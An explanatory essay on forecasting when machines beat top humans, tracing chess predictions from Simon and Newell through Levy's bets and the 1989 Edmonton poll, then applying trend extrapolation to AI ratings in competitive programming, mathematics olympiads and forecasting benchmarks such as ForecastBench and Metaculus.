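Many people who predicted when a program would beat the world champion relied on what they knew about chess or computers instead of fitting a line to ratings. Expert judgement can include facts that a rating series leaves out, such as a machine under construction or a weakness that programmers don't know how to fix. But experts can also give too much weight to their hopes or to the last game they saw.

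### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, made the most famous of these predictions. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains a speech that Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also expected that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the main passages of the speech.

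Simon based his prediction on a few working programs and the speed of recent research. One program could discover proofs, another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Nobody had a series of ratings to check the predicted date against. Going from about 800, the level of Bernstein's program, to 2700 in ten years would have required a gain of 190 points a year, five times the rate that programs later achieved. At the end of the ten years, MacHack was playing at about 1500. The clause about the rules doesn't make the prediction correct, because no program of 1967 could have won the title under any rules.

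Simon never withdrew his prediction. When a philosopher asked him for a reference for it a year after Deep Blue's win, he replied that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He was right that a program would beat the champion, but his date was 30 years too early. A chess expert who heard the prediction in 1957 was a better judge of it. In a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he says he had read about Simon's program and laughed at the prediction "because I knew too much about chess".

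### Levy's bets

David Levy also knew a lot about chess, and he backed his doubts with money. At a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy, an AI researcher at Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy's own account, *The Levy Bet* in Levy and Newborn (1982), names McCarthy, though some later accounts say that Levy bet against Newell.

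In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy says he was earning £895 a year at the time. A few weeks earlier he had easily beaten one of the programs of the day. Two more people later joined McCarthy's side for £250 each. One of them, Seymour Papert of MIT, had wanted to give programs only five years. Michie added £250 around 1974, which brought the total to £1,250.

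In 1978 Levy played the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto and won 3.5–1.5. He made slow moves whose purpose lay beyond the program's search depth, and he lost only the game in which he experimented with sharp tactics. McCarthy paid and wrote that he didn't mind losing. He had chosen his date expecting an intelligent program to win the bet, but all the real progress had come from brute-force search.

Levy was changing his mind during those ten years. In 1973 he doubted that a program would gain the International Master title before 2000, but Hitech passed the rating level for it in 1988. He also thought in 1973 that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, in an interview excerpted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he was certain that a computer would become champion, though he named no year. He reasoned that computers would probably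 be 100,000 to a million times faster within a decade. Chess machines gained far less speed than that. Rocks's newspaper column of February 1989, *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, puts the best programs of the late 1970s at 4,000 positions a second and Deep Thought at 700,000, which is 175 times as many.

Levy's second bet, for $1,000, ran for five years, and he won it by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. Before his match with Deep Thought in 1989, he predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did.

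### A fixed opponent and a champion

McCarthy's bet was about a much lower level than the world title. Levy puts his 1978 rating at 2360 to 2370, about 435 points below the 2800 used earlier for Kasparov. Programs would need almost 12 years to close that gap at the long-run slope of 37.6 points a year, and a little over seven at the faster 1980s slope of 59 points a year. Kasparov lost seven and a half years after Levy did. Levy also stopped competing against humans in 1978, so his level probably fell while the champion's was rising.

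An even-money bet also gives less information than a forecast, because it shows only that each side thinks its own chance of winning is better than half. McCarthy would have made the same bet whether he expected a program to beat Levy in 1971 or in 1977.

People nonetheless treated Levy's wins as evidence about when a program would beat the world champion. Robinson (1995) estimated that a planned machine would have a rating near 3000, then warned against the overconfidence that had made top computer scientists lose their bets with Levy. Deep Thought had beaten Levy more than five years earlier, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov two years later.

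Another chess programmer, Steven Edwards, bet on both kinds of target. In 1985 he wagered $50 that a program would reach 2400 on the US scale before the end of 1990, and he won because Hitech did so. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching world-champion status by the end of 1995, and missed by 17 months if Deep Blue's match counts as reaching it. He described both wagers in the newsgroup discussion *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993).

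### Grandmasters and panels

Strong players were no better at dating the event than computer scientists, though they erred in the other direction. Winter, in *Chess and Computers*, collects their statements from the original magazines and books. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine:

- Yuri Averbakh thought that in about 35 years a machine would be able to compete with masters and even grandmasters. Deep Thought did it in 25.
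- Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said that a machine could not play better than a man.
- David Bronstein guessed that by 2000 there would be separate championships for humans and machines, and he was right.

Also in 1963, the chess writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title "for centuries to come", unless someone built a fantastically fast computer. IBM later built such a computer, so the forecast is hard to fault.

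Hsu and colleagues report that in January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In 1989, Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him.

According to the Computer History Museum, a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. Programs had improved from MacHack's 1500 in 1967 to 2200 in 1983, a rise of 44 points a year. Extending that line gives 2700 in 1994 and 2800 in 1996, so simple arithmetic could already provide a usable date when the panel met.

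In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) extrapolated from program ratings between 1967 and 1985 and estimated a date of 1994.

### The Edmonton poll

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave the year in which they thought a program would be able to defeat the world champion. Levy and Monroe Newborn printed the answers in a 1991 book, and Jay Whitley summarised them in the newsgroup discussion. The mean was 2005, and Whitley read the median as about 2000. He also passed on five individual answers:

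- Feng-hsiung Hsu, of the Deep Thought team: 1994
- Larry Kaufman, later of the Rybka team: 1995
- Robert Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz: 2000
- David Levy: 2014
- David Cahlander: never

The median summarizes expert predictions better than the mean. Because "never" has no numerical value, the mean leaves out the most sceptical experts and comes out too early for the whole group. The median can include them, since "never" counts as later than any date.

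Levy made one forecast from a trend line and another from his own judgment, which allows an unusually clean comparison of the two methods. His 1986 trend line was three years too early, and his 1989 personal estimate was 17 years too late. All the new information he had by 1989 pointed to faster progress than he had seen in 1986, so he evidently didn't believe his own trend line.

Whitley put the same question to the newsgroup in March 1993. Several people asked whether he meant a single game or a match. Three people guessed a year for a single game. Two said 1996, the year Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game, and one said 1993. Seven answers can be read as predictions for a match: 1994, 1996, 2003, 2008, 2010–2020, 2020 and never. The median, 2008, was 11 years too late, since Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997, only four years after Whitley asked. The person who said "never"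 doubted that a champion would agree to a match once machines had started winning games. Another suggested that lots of money would persuade a champion to play.

The 2010–2020 prediction came from Hyatt, who had earlier, in Edmonton, predicted 2000. He had spent two years on a problem with isolated passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop but no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes ties down the pieces that have to defend it, and a program can't search far enough ahead to tell which will happen. At a tournament two weeks earlier, his program had been lucky to draw after creating one. He concluded that the best humans would survive the machines' tactics until programs had much better chess knowledge.

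Hyatt described a real weakness, but a program can win a match without fixing every weakness if it gains more from its strengths than it loses elsewhere. Experts who work on a program every day see its faults in detail, but they can't picture as clearly what a machine a hundred times faster will do. Ken Thompson seems to have made a similar misjudgement in 1981. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) cites him for the view that brute force might have hit "a brick wall", two years before his own machine, Belle, was playing at master level.

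### Scoring the forecasts

After the match in New York, Levy (1997) himself compared two decades of predictions with two extrapolations in *Crystal Balls: The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*. One extrapolation was based on positions examined per second and the other on rating points gained per year.

The table below gives each forecast's error in whole years, measured from Deep Blue's match win in 1997, with a minus sign for dates that were too early. It includes a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1990 extrapolated the rise in program ratings and predicted 1998.

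| Made | Forecaster | Date forecast | Error in years | Forecast wait ÷ actual wait | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | 1967 | −30 | 0.25 | Judgement |
| 1986 | Levy | 1994 | −3 | 0.73 | Rating trend |
| 1989 | Berliner | 1992 | −5 | 0.38 | Judgement |
| 1989 | Kaufman | 1995 | −2 | 0.75 | Judgement |
| 1989 | Hyatt | 2000 | +3 | 1.38 | Judgement |
| 1989 | Levy | 2014 | +17 | 3.13 | Judgement |
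| 1989 | Edmonton poll, median | 2000 | +3 | 1.38 | Judgement |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | 1992 | −5 | 0.29 | Computing |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | 1998 | +1 | 1.14 | Rating trend |
| 1993 | Hyatt | 2010–2020 | +18 (midpoint) | 5.50 | Judgement |
| 1993 | López-Ortiz | 2022 | +25 | 7.25 | Judgement |
| 1993 | Newsgroup, median | 2008 | +11 | 3.75 | Judgement |
| 1995 | Russell and Norvig | 1997 | 0 | 1.00 | Rating trend |

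The errors did not shrink steadily as the event approached. Simon and Newell's error was the largest, but they made their forecast 40 years before the event. The 1993 forecasts were worse than those of 1989, even though the event was half as far away. Hyatt's error grew from 3 years to 18.

The error in years also makes optimistic forecasts look better when they are made close to the event. A forecast made three years before the event can be at most three years too early, but there is no limit on how late it can be. The ratio in the fifth column removes this effect by dividing the predicted wait by the true wait. By this measure Hsu's team, which was building the machine, did about as badly as Simon and Newell. The forecasts based on judgement range from a quarter of the true wait to more than seven times as long, while the three based on rating trends all have ratios between 0.73 and 1.14.

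### Whether the trend lines really did better

Excluding the two group medians, the median error is 17 years for the seven judgements and one year for the three rating trends. If the basis of a forecast made no difference to its accuracy, three forecasts picked at random from these ten would do as well as the rating trends about one time in 40. The result is weaker evidence than those odds suggest, for several reasons.

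People remember Russell and Norvig's forecast and Kurzweil's because they came true. Without those two, only Levy's 1986 line remains, and it was off by three years. Hyatt's first judgement was equally close, and Kaufman's was closer. The Edmonton poll has the advantage of including everyone who answered, and its median was also off by three years.

Wildly wrong predictions are also more likely to be quoted, because they make good stories. Muehlhauser (2016) traced early forecasts about AI in general to their original sources and found that later writers often exaggerate them. *Life* magazine, for example, quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The Berliner row in the table has a similar problem. It comes from Rocks's column, which calls Berliner the head of the Deep Thought project,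 but Hsu and colleagues say that no faculty member who worked on computer chess had any connection with the project. Within about a year of the column, Berliner argued in print that deeper search alone would not produce a champion.

The definition of the event matters even more. Hyatt, who had taken part in the Edmonton poll, said that the question meant winning a match to become world champion. Some of the forecasters who gave late dates may have been thinking of clear superiority, which programs reached in 2005 or 2006. If the forecasts are scored against 2005, the mean of the Edmonton poll is exactly right, and the median error is ten years for the judgements and eight for the rating trends, which removes most of the difference between the two methods.

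### Setting the weights

Outside chess, experts have an even poorer record of predicting dates. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence in general. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Chess experts had an easier task because they could see from rating lists how far programs had come.

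The spread of the experts' answers gives a rough idea of how much weight to give one expert. The four dated answers that Whitley lists from Edmonton have a standard deviation of about 9 years, while the 1989 trend forecast had a standard error of about 3.3 years. The usual rule for combining independent, unbiased estimates weights each by one over its squared error, which gives a single expert about 11 per cent of the weight and the trend forecast about 89 per cent.

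A poll of 43 experts should get more weight than a single expert, but not 43 times more. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each expert but keeps those they all share, for example from having watched the same games. If shared errors make up half of the variance, the poll should get about 20 per cent of the weight; if they make up only an eighth, it should get nearly half. In 1989, a forecaster with a trend date of 1994 and a poll median of 2000 would have predicted early 1995 with the first weight and late 1996 with the second. Both are closer to the actual year, 1997, than the trend date alone. One good result proves little, though, and the same mixing would have made Kurzweil's forecast of 1998 worse.

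The weights should also depend on what an expert knows that the ratings don't reflect. Hsu's team's published plan for a much faster machine was this kind of knowledge and deserved a lot of weight, though its target date of 1992 deserved much less. Hyatt's pawn problem was also specific knowledge, but programs had gained rating points for decades without solving problems like it, so their effect was already included in the trend line.

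## Applying the method to contests in programming, mathematics and forecasting

Since 2024, language models have climbed several scales designed to measure human skill. Forecasters can try the steps that worked on chess on these scales too. Competitive programming is the closest parallel to chess because programmers have Elo-style ratings.

### Ratings in competitive programming

Codeforces, a website that has held programming contests since 2010, rates contestants by their results against one another, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes. An AI system's rating on this scale is usually an estimate. The developer gives the system problems from past contests, works out where it would have finished, and finds the rating that corresponds to that place.

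| Reported | System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model | 808 |
| September 2024 | o1-ioi, an OpenAI model prepared for programming contests | 1807 |
| December 2024 | o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model | 2727 |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 |

The first two ratings come from simulated contests that allowed ten submissions, according to an OpenAI text that the Codeforces user sberens reposted. Another user, dhuamanilu (2026), took the last rating from Google's report, which states that the model used no tools. The top human rating is about 4000, which the Belarusian programmer Gennady Korotkevich was the first to pass, in late 2024.

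In December 2024 a forecaster could have drawn a line through the two latest ratings, which were 14 weeks and 920 points apart, and predicted a rating of 4000 by the spring of 2025. The next 728 points took almost 14 months, a rate of about 635 points a year. At that rate the remaining 545 points would take ten more months, until the end of 2026. The forecaster in 2024 would have treated the difference between two designs as a yearly trend, as in the line drawn from Hitech to Deep Thought. The later forecast also rests on only two ratings, and they come from different companies.

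The rating also depends on what counts as the program. *Solvita* (2026) reports tests of three language models on 76 problems from 12 Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. On their own, the models levelled off between 2700 and 2850. With an agentic loop, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and passes results back to it, all three reached at least 3000. The loop therefore added at least 150 points, which is about three months of progress at the recent slope. A forecaster should decide in advance whether to allow such additions.

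Ratings may also be unreliable when a contest is too easy for the program. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports its model's results on 53 problems from Codeforces's second division as the share solved instead of a rating. The paper's reason is that leading systems do so well in that division that their ratings may be statistical outliers.

### Contest, rating or official ranking

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Tokyo that o3 ranked about 175th among competitive programmers and that an internal model ranked about 50th. He thought the company might reach first place by the end of the year. Whether he was right depends on which event he meant by reaching first place, just as the answer in chess depends on which of the four definitions is used.

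Judged by one contest result, he was right with more than three months to spare. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, the world final for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model that chose which solutions to submit. OpenAI said the system's first answer was correct for 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the hardest on the ninth submission.

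A lead of one problem out of 12 is about as convincing as Deep Blue's lead of one point. The system solved all 12, so it couldn't have won by more. According to TechSpot, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind, whose system would have placed second, had officially entered. Google DeepMind (2025) says its system still competed live online under the contest's rules. The company also reported gold-medal performance on the 2023 and 2024 finals, but those problems were already public.

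Better evidence came from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, which scored 213 points under the contest's limit on submissions. It scored 362, enough for a gold medal, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. Two years later Ultra-CC scored 535.4 at the live event, while the best human scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes this as the first time an AI system outscored the top contestant on any IOI problem set.

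Ultra-CC had the same time limits, submission platform and internet restrictions as the pupils, and its developers made a single attempt. They had adapted it to the competition, but their general version later averaged about 522 points on the same problems, 23 more than the best human. The contest win seems solid, but it shows less about the top of the human scale in programming, because the contestants were school pupils and the world's best programmers are mostly older.

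Altman's forecast looks premature when judged by ratings. Two months after his deadline, Gemini was rated 3455, still 545 points below the top human. The Elo formula gives a program that far behind a 4 per cent chance of finishing ahead of the top human in a contest. That low chance is hard to reconcile with the contest results, though the systems, opponents and formats all differed.

An official first place on Codeforces was impossible for a program throughout 2025, because the site has prohibited AI tools in rated contests since 14 September 2024, even for people who take part unofficially. Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast made an exception for rules that might bar a computer from competition, and programming now has such a rule. Codeforces can't check compliance, though, so some of the human ratings may include help from AI. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On*, contestants who rely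 on AI without the underlying skill tend to lose rating points, which is one reason to think the effect is limited.

None of the three kinds of evidence is enough to show that a program is reliably better than the best human. A contest win covers only that contest, a simulated rating depends on too many of the developer's choices, and the official ranking excludes machines. A forecaster could ask when one fixed system will finish ahead of the top-rated human in at least 15 of 20 live contests that both enter. A system only as strong as that human would do so by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

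### The mathematics olympiad

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is also for school pupils, contestants solve six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 in 2024. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported 35, and in 2026 two companies reported 42. A straight line through these results rises by seven points a year and gives 49 for 2027, which is above the maximum.

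Seven of the 666 human contestants in 2026 also scored 42. That is the maximum mark, so a program can match the best contestants but can't pass them. In the crossing-date formula, the gap H − R can shrink to zero and then stays there, however much better the programs become. Olympiad marks therefore can't be used to determine when AI will be better than the best olympiad contestants.

Showing even parity takes more than one perfect paper. If a program solves each olympiad problem with probability p, and the problems are independent, it gets all six right with probability p^6. This is 5 per cent when p is 0.61, so one perfect paper doesn't rule out a program that fails about two problems in six on average. Five perfect papers in a row, or 30 problems, would raise the lower limit on p from 0.61 to about 0.90.

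The companies also decided which results to announce, so the public would have seen the same two perfect scores if ten had tried and only the successful ones had reported. Time taken or the number of attempts could separate programs that all score 42, but only if an independent organiser recorded them for both humans and machines. A harder test can also restore some ability to measure differences among the best programs, though AI systems have since saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath as well.

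### A worked example from forecasting

The accuracy of probability forecasts is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and right scores 0.

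ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses this score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms, and the rest are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia. Because the humans and the newer systems answered different questions, the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty.

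The event to predict is parity, which occurs when the best AI system's overall score equals the score of the superforecasters' median forecast. Parity corresponds to a rating crossover in chess and doesn't require the system to be clearly better.

*Measurement.* *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 the best system, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The gap was 0.020.

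*Extrapolation.* The best systems were improving by about 0.016 a year. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so g is zero, and the wait is 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years. The predicted date is late May 2026 if the wait starts at GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or January 2027 if it starts in October 2025, when no listed system had yet beaten GPT-4.5.

Bastani and colleagues projected November 2026. Their line differs from both calculations because it doesn't pass through GPT-4.5. Extending the line back from November 2026 at 0.016 a year puts it at 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was half a year ahead of the trend. On market questions, GPT-4.5 could copy the current market forecast from the prompt, and it gave exactly that number on 26 of 122 questions. The best score so far was therefore probably too favorable a starting point for a projection, as it was with Deep Thought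 in 1989.

To estimate the range, we assume standard errors of 0.005 for each of the two scores and 0.003 a year for the slope. Over 1.25 years, the slope error grows to about 0.004. The combined error is √(0.005² + 0.005² + 0.004²), or about 0.008, and dividing it by 0.016 a year gives half a year. A 95 per cent interval extends about a year either side of November 2026. The published interval, from December 2025 to January 2028, is nearly the same width.

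For Brier scores, the ceiling on skill is the lowest achievable score, which must be above 0 because nobody can foresee everything. How far above is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film revenues, which could mean that the best humans are already near the limit. The blog's author still gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond them, partly because sports leagues work hard to keep results unpredictable.

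The limit affects the date even if it lies below the human score. GPT-4 scored 0.131 in March 2023. Suppose that since then the systems' distance from the best possible score has shrunk by a constant percentage each year. Counting from GPT-4.5's release, parity comes in the following months:

| Best possible score | Parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | October 2026 |
| 0.05 | April 2027 |
| 0.07 | Early 2028 |
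| 0.081 or higher | Never |

*Expert opinion.* The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would match top forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two years. Averaging the midpoints of their ranges gives 2032, which neither expected. The measured gap was little more than one year's progress, so a forecaster had good reason to side with Cowen.

A reasonable forecast in October 2025 would have had a median of November 2026 and a range from the end of 2025 to the middle of 2028. The range ends later than the published interval to allow for the possibility that the best achievable score is close to the superforecasters' score.

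### How the parity date moved

The projected date for overall parity stayed at November 2026 until the institute announced in July that AI had probably got there.

| Published | Overall parity | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval December 2025 to January 2028) | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027) | June 2026 | August 2026 |
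| July 2026 | Likely reached | Reached in May | One company's system ranked above the superforecasters |

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the January figures. The best AI systems then scored 0.102 and trailed by 0.017, which puts the superforecasters at 0.085 instead of the earlier 0.081. No superforecaster had answered a new question in between, so the change probably comes from recalculating the difficulty adjustment. At 0.016 a year, this change alone moves the crossing by about three months.

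The July announcement, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, came four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. But it used a weaker definition of parity than equal scores, reporting that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the closest of them from the company Cassi AI. Poor data cause this definition to be met sooner, because a system with few resolved questions has a wide error margin and is harder to distinguish from any forecaster. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

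Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores were frozen. Its *Not So Fast* compares the superforecasters to runners who left the track two years earlier. The company has a commercial interest, but the objection is sound. The institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Setting g to zero made the forecast easy to calculate, but it also meant comparing the program with the superforecasters of 2024.

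The market questions have a further weakness, which is that a system can match the market's accuracy by copying the supplied price, without forecasting anything. Dominus (2026) therefore tested whether forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about 26 false successes by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

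### Tournaments against living forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having its professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems in each season. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass these professionals by the middle of 2027. The platform compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI entrants. An average of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and negative numbers mean that the humans won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the AI team's scores:

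| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A line fitted to the first four seasons falls by 3.5 points a quarter, so a forecaster in mid-2025 would have concluded that AI was falling further behind and would never catch up. Less than a year later the teams were almost level. As in Sonas's 2003 chess analysis, the samples were too small to show the true slope. Metaculus notes that the AI team's true level could have been −15 in all four seasons.

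The latest difference, 0.26 points, has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. Either team could really be 6 points better, so the result doesn't establish a tie. Individual rankings still favour the humans. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI entrant in summer 2026, down from nine in spring.

In the same season, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September 2026. This result and the professionals' narrow win are both too imprecise to contradict each other, although they seem to conflict.

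The spring season shows how much luck a single tournament involves. The best professional averaged 25.3 points per question and the best AI system 20.5, each with a 95 per cent margin of a little over 6 points, from almost 100 questions. In a tournament with 50 questions, the margins would be about 40 per cent wider. Even if the professional's true lead were 4.8 points, the AI system would finish ahead in about one such tournament in five, assuming that their errors are independent. Errors on shared questions partly cancel, which lowers that chance, but each additional AI entrant makes it more likely that an AI system will finish first.

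*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests. They are better evidence when they repeat. Preseen's system had come third in the spring Cup, so the summer result was at least not an isolated success.

All these results concern ordinary questions about what will happen. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, are closer to what decision-makers need. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Forecasting when AI will match top superforecasters on these questions would require a separate H, R and slope.

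### Language models at the chessboard

Developers also test general language models at chess without help from a chess engine. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated one OpenAI model's rating at about 1750 and found illegal moves in roughly 16 per cent of its games. When o3 won an exhibition tournament for language models in August 2025, Carlsen guessed that it played at about 1200. Both estimates are far too old to be the starting point for a forecast made in late 2026, given how quickly the same kind of system improved at programming.

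Illegal moves limit a model's rating just as flawed questions limit a test score. A model that forfeits 16 per cent of its games through illegal moves can score at most 84 per cent. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of 288 points, so the model's performance rating can't exceed its opponents' average rating by more than that. If the organiser lets the model try again after an illegal move, the limit disappears. A forecast therefore has to state the rule for illegal moves as well as the time control.

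On the prediction site Manifold, people have been betting on whether a language model will beat a grandmaster rated above 2700 by the end of 2028. The model needs to win only a single game, which is the easiest of the four chess events. A model rated 400 points below the grandmaster might win 5 per cent of its games and draw another 8 per cent. At that rate, it would have a 64 per cent chance of winning at least one of 20 games. The date therefore depends heavily on how many grandmasters agree to play.

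### Differences from the chess record

In 1989 a chess forecaster had ratings going back 32 years. The Codeforces series above covers 17 months, and ForecastBench's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 are less than two years apart. Neither record is long enough to test a forecasting procedure on many starting years.

Programming systems have also improved about 17 times as fast as chess programs did, gaining 635 rating points a year against 37.6. A rating error of 100 points therefore moves the crossing date by two months, compared with almost three years in chess. The choice of event affects the date far more, since the collegiate final and the projected rating crossover are 15 months apart.

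Unlike chess, programming and mathematics contests need new problems every year. A change in a program's score can therefore come from the change in problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) reports a system's average score on three olympiad tasks, each marked out of 100. The system averaged 67 on a task from 2022 but 25 on one from 2025. Human contestants averaged between 36 and 39 on each of the three.

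The decline from older to newer tasks would make sense if the system had seen the older ones in training, but with only three tasks, it's also possible that the newer ones suited it less. OpenAI's o3 raises the same question. It passed the gold threshold on the 2024 informatics problems with only 50 submissions, but *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) says this test was run after the contest, using a version of o3 trained on more recent data. A chess program could also memorise openings, but its opponent could always play a move outside them.

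Developers also produced most of the programming and mathematics results themselves. They chose the system, the number of attempts and the time of publication, whereas Hitech and Deep Thought earned their ratings in tournaments that other people organised. Sarma and colleagues recommend that evaluators outside the leading laboratories keep private test sets and add new questions regularly. Until that happens, live events such as the 2026 informatics olympiad provide the best data available, but only one new data point a year.
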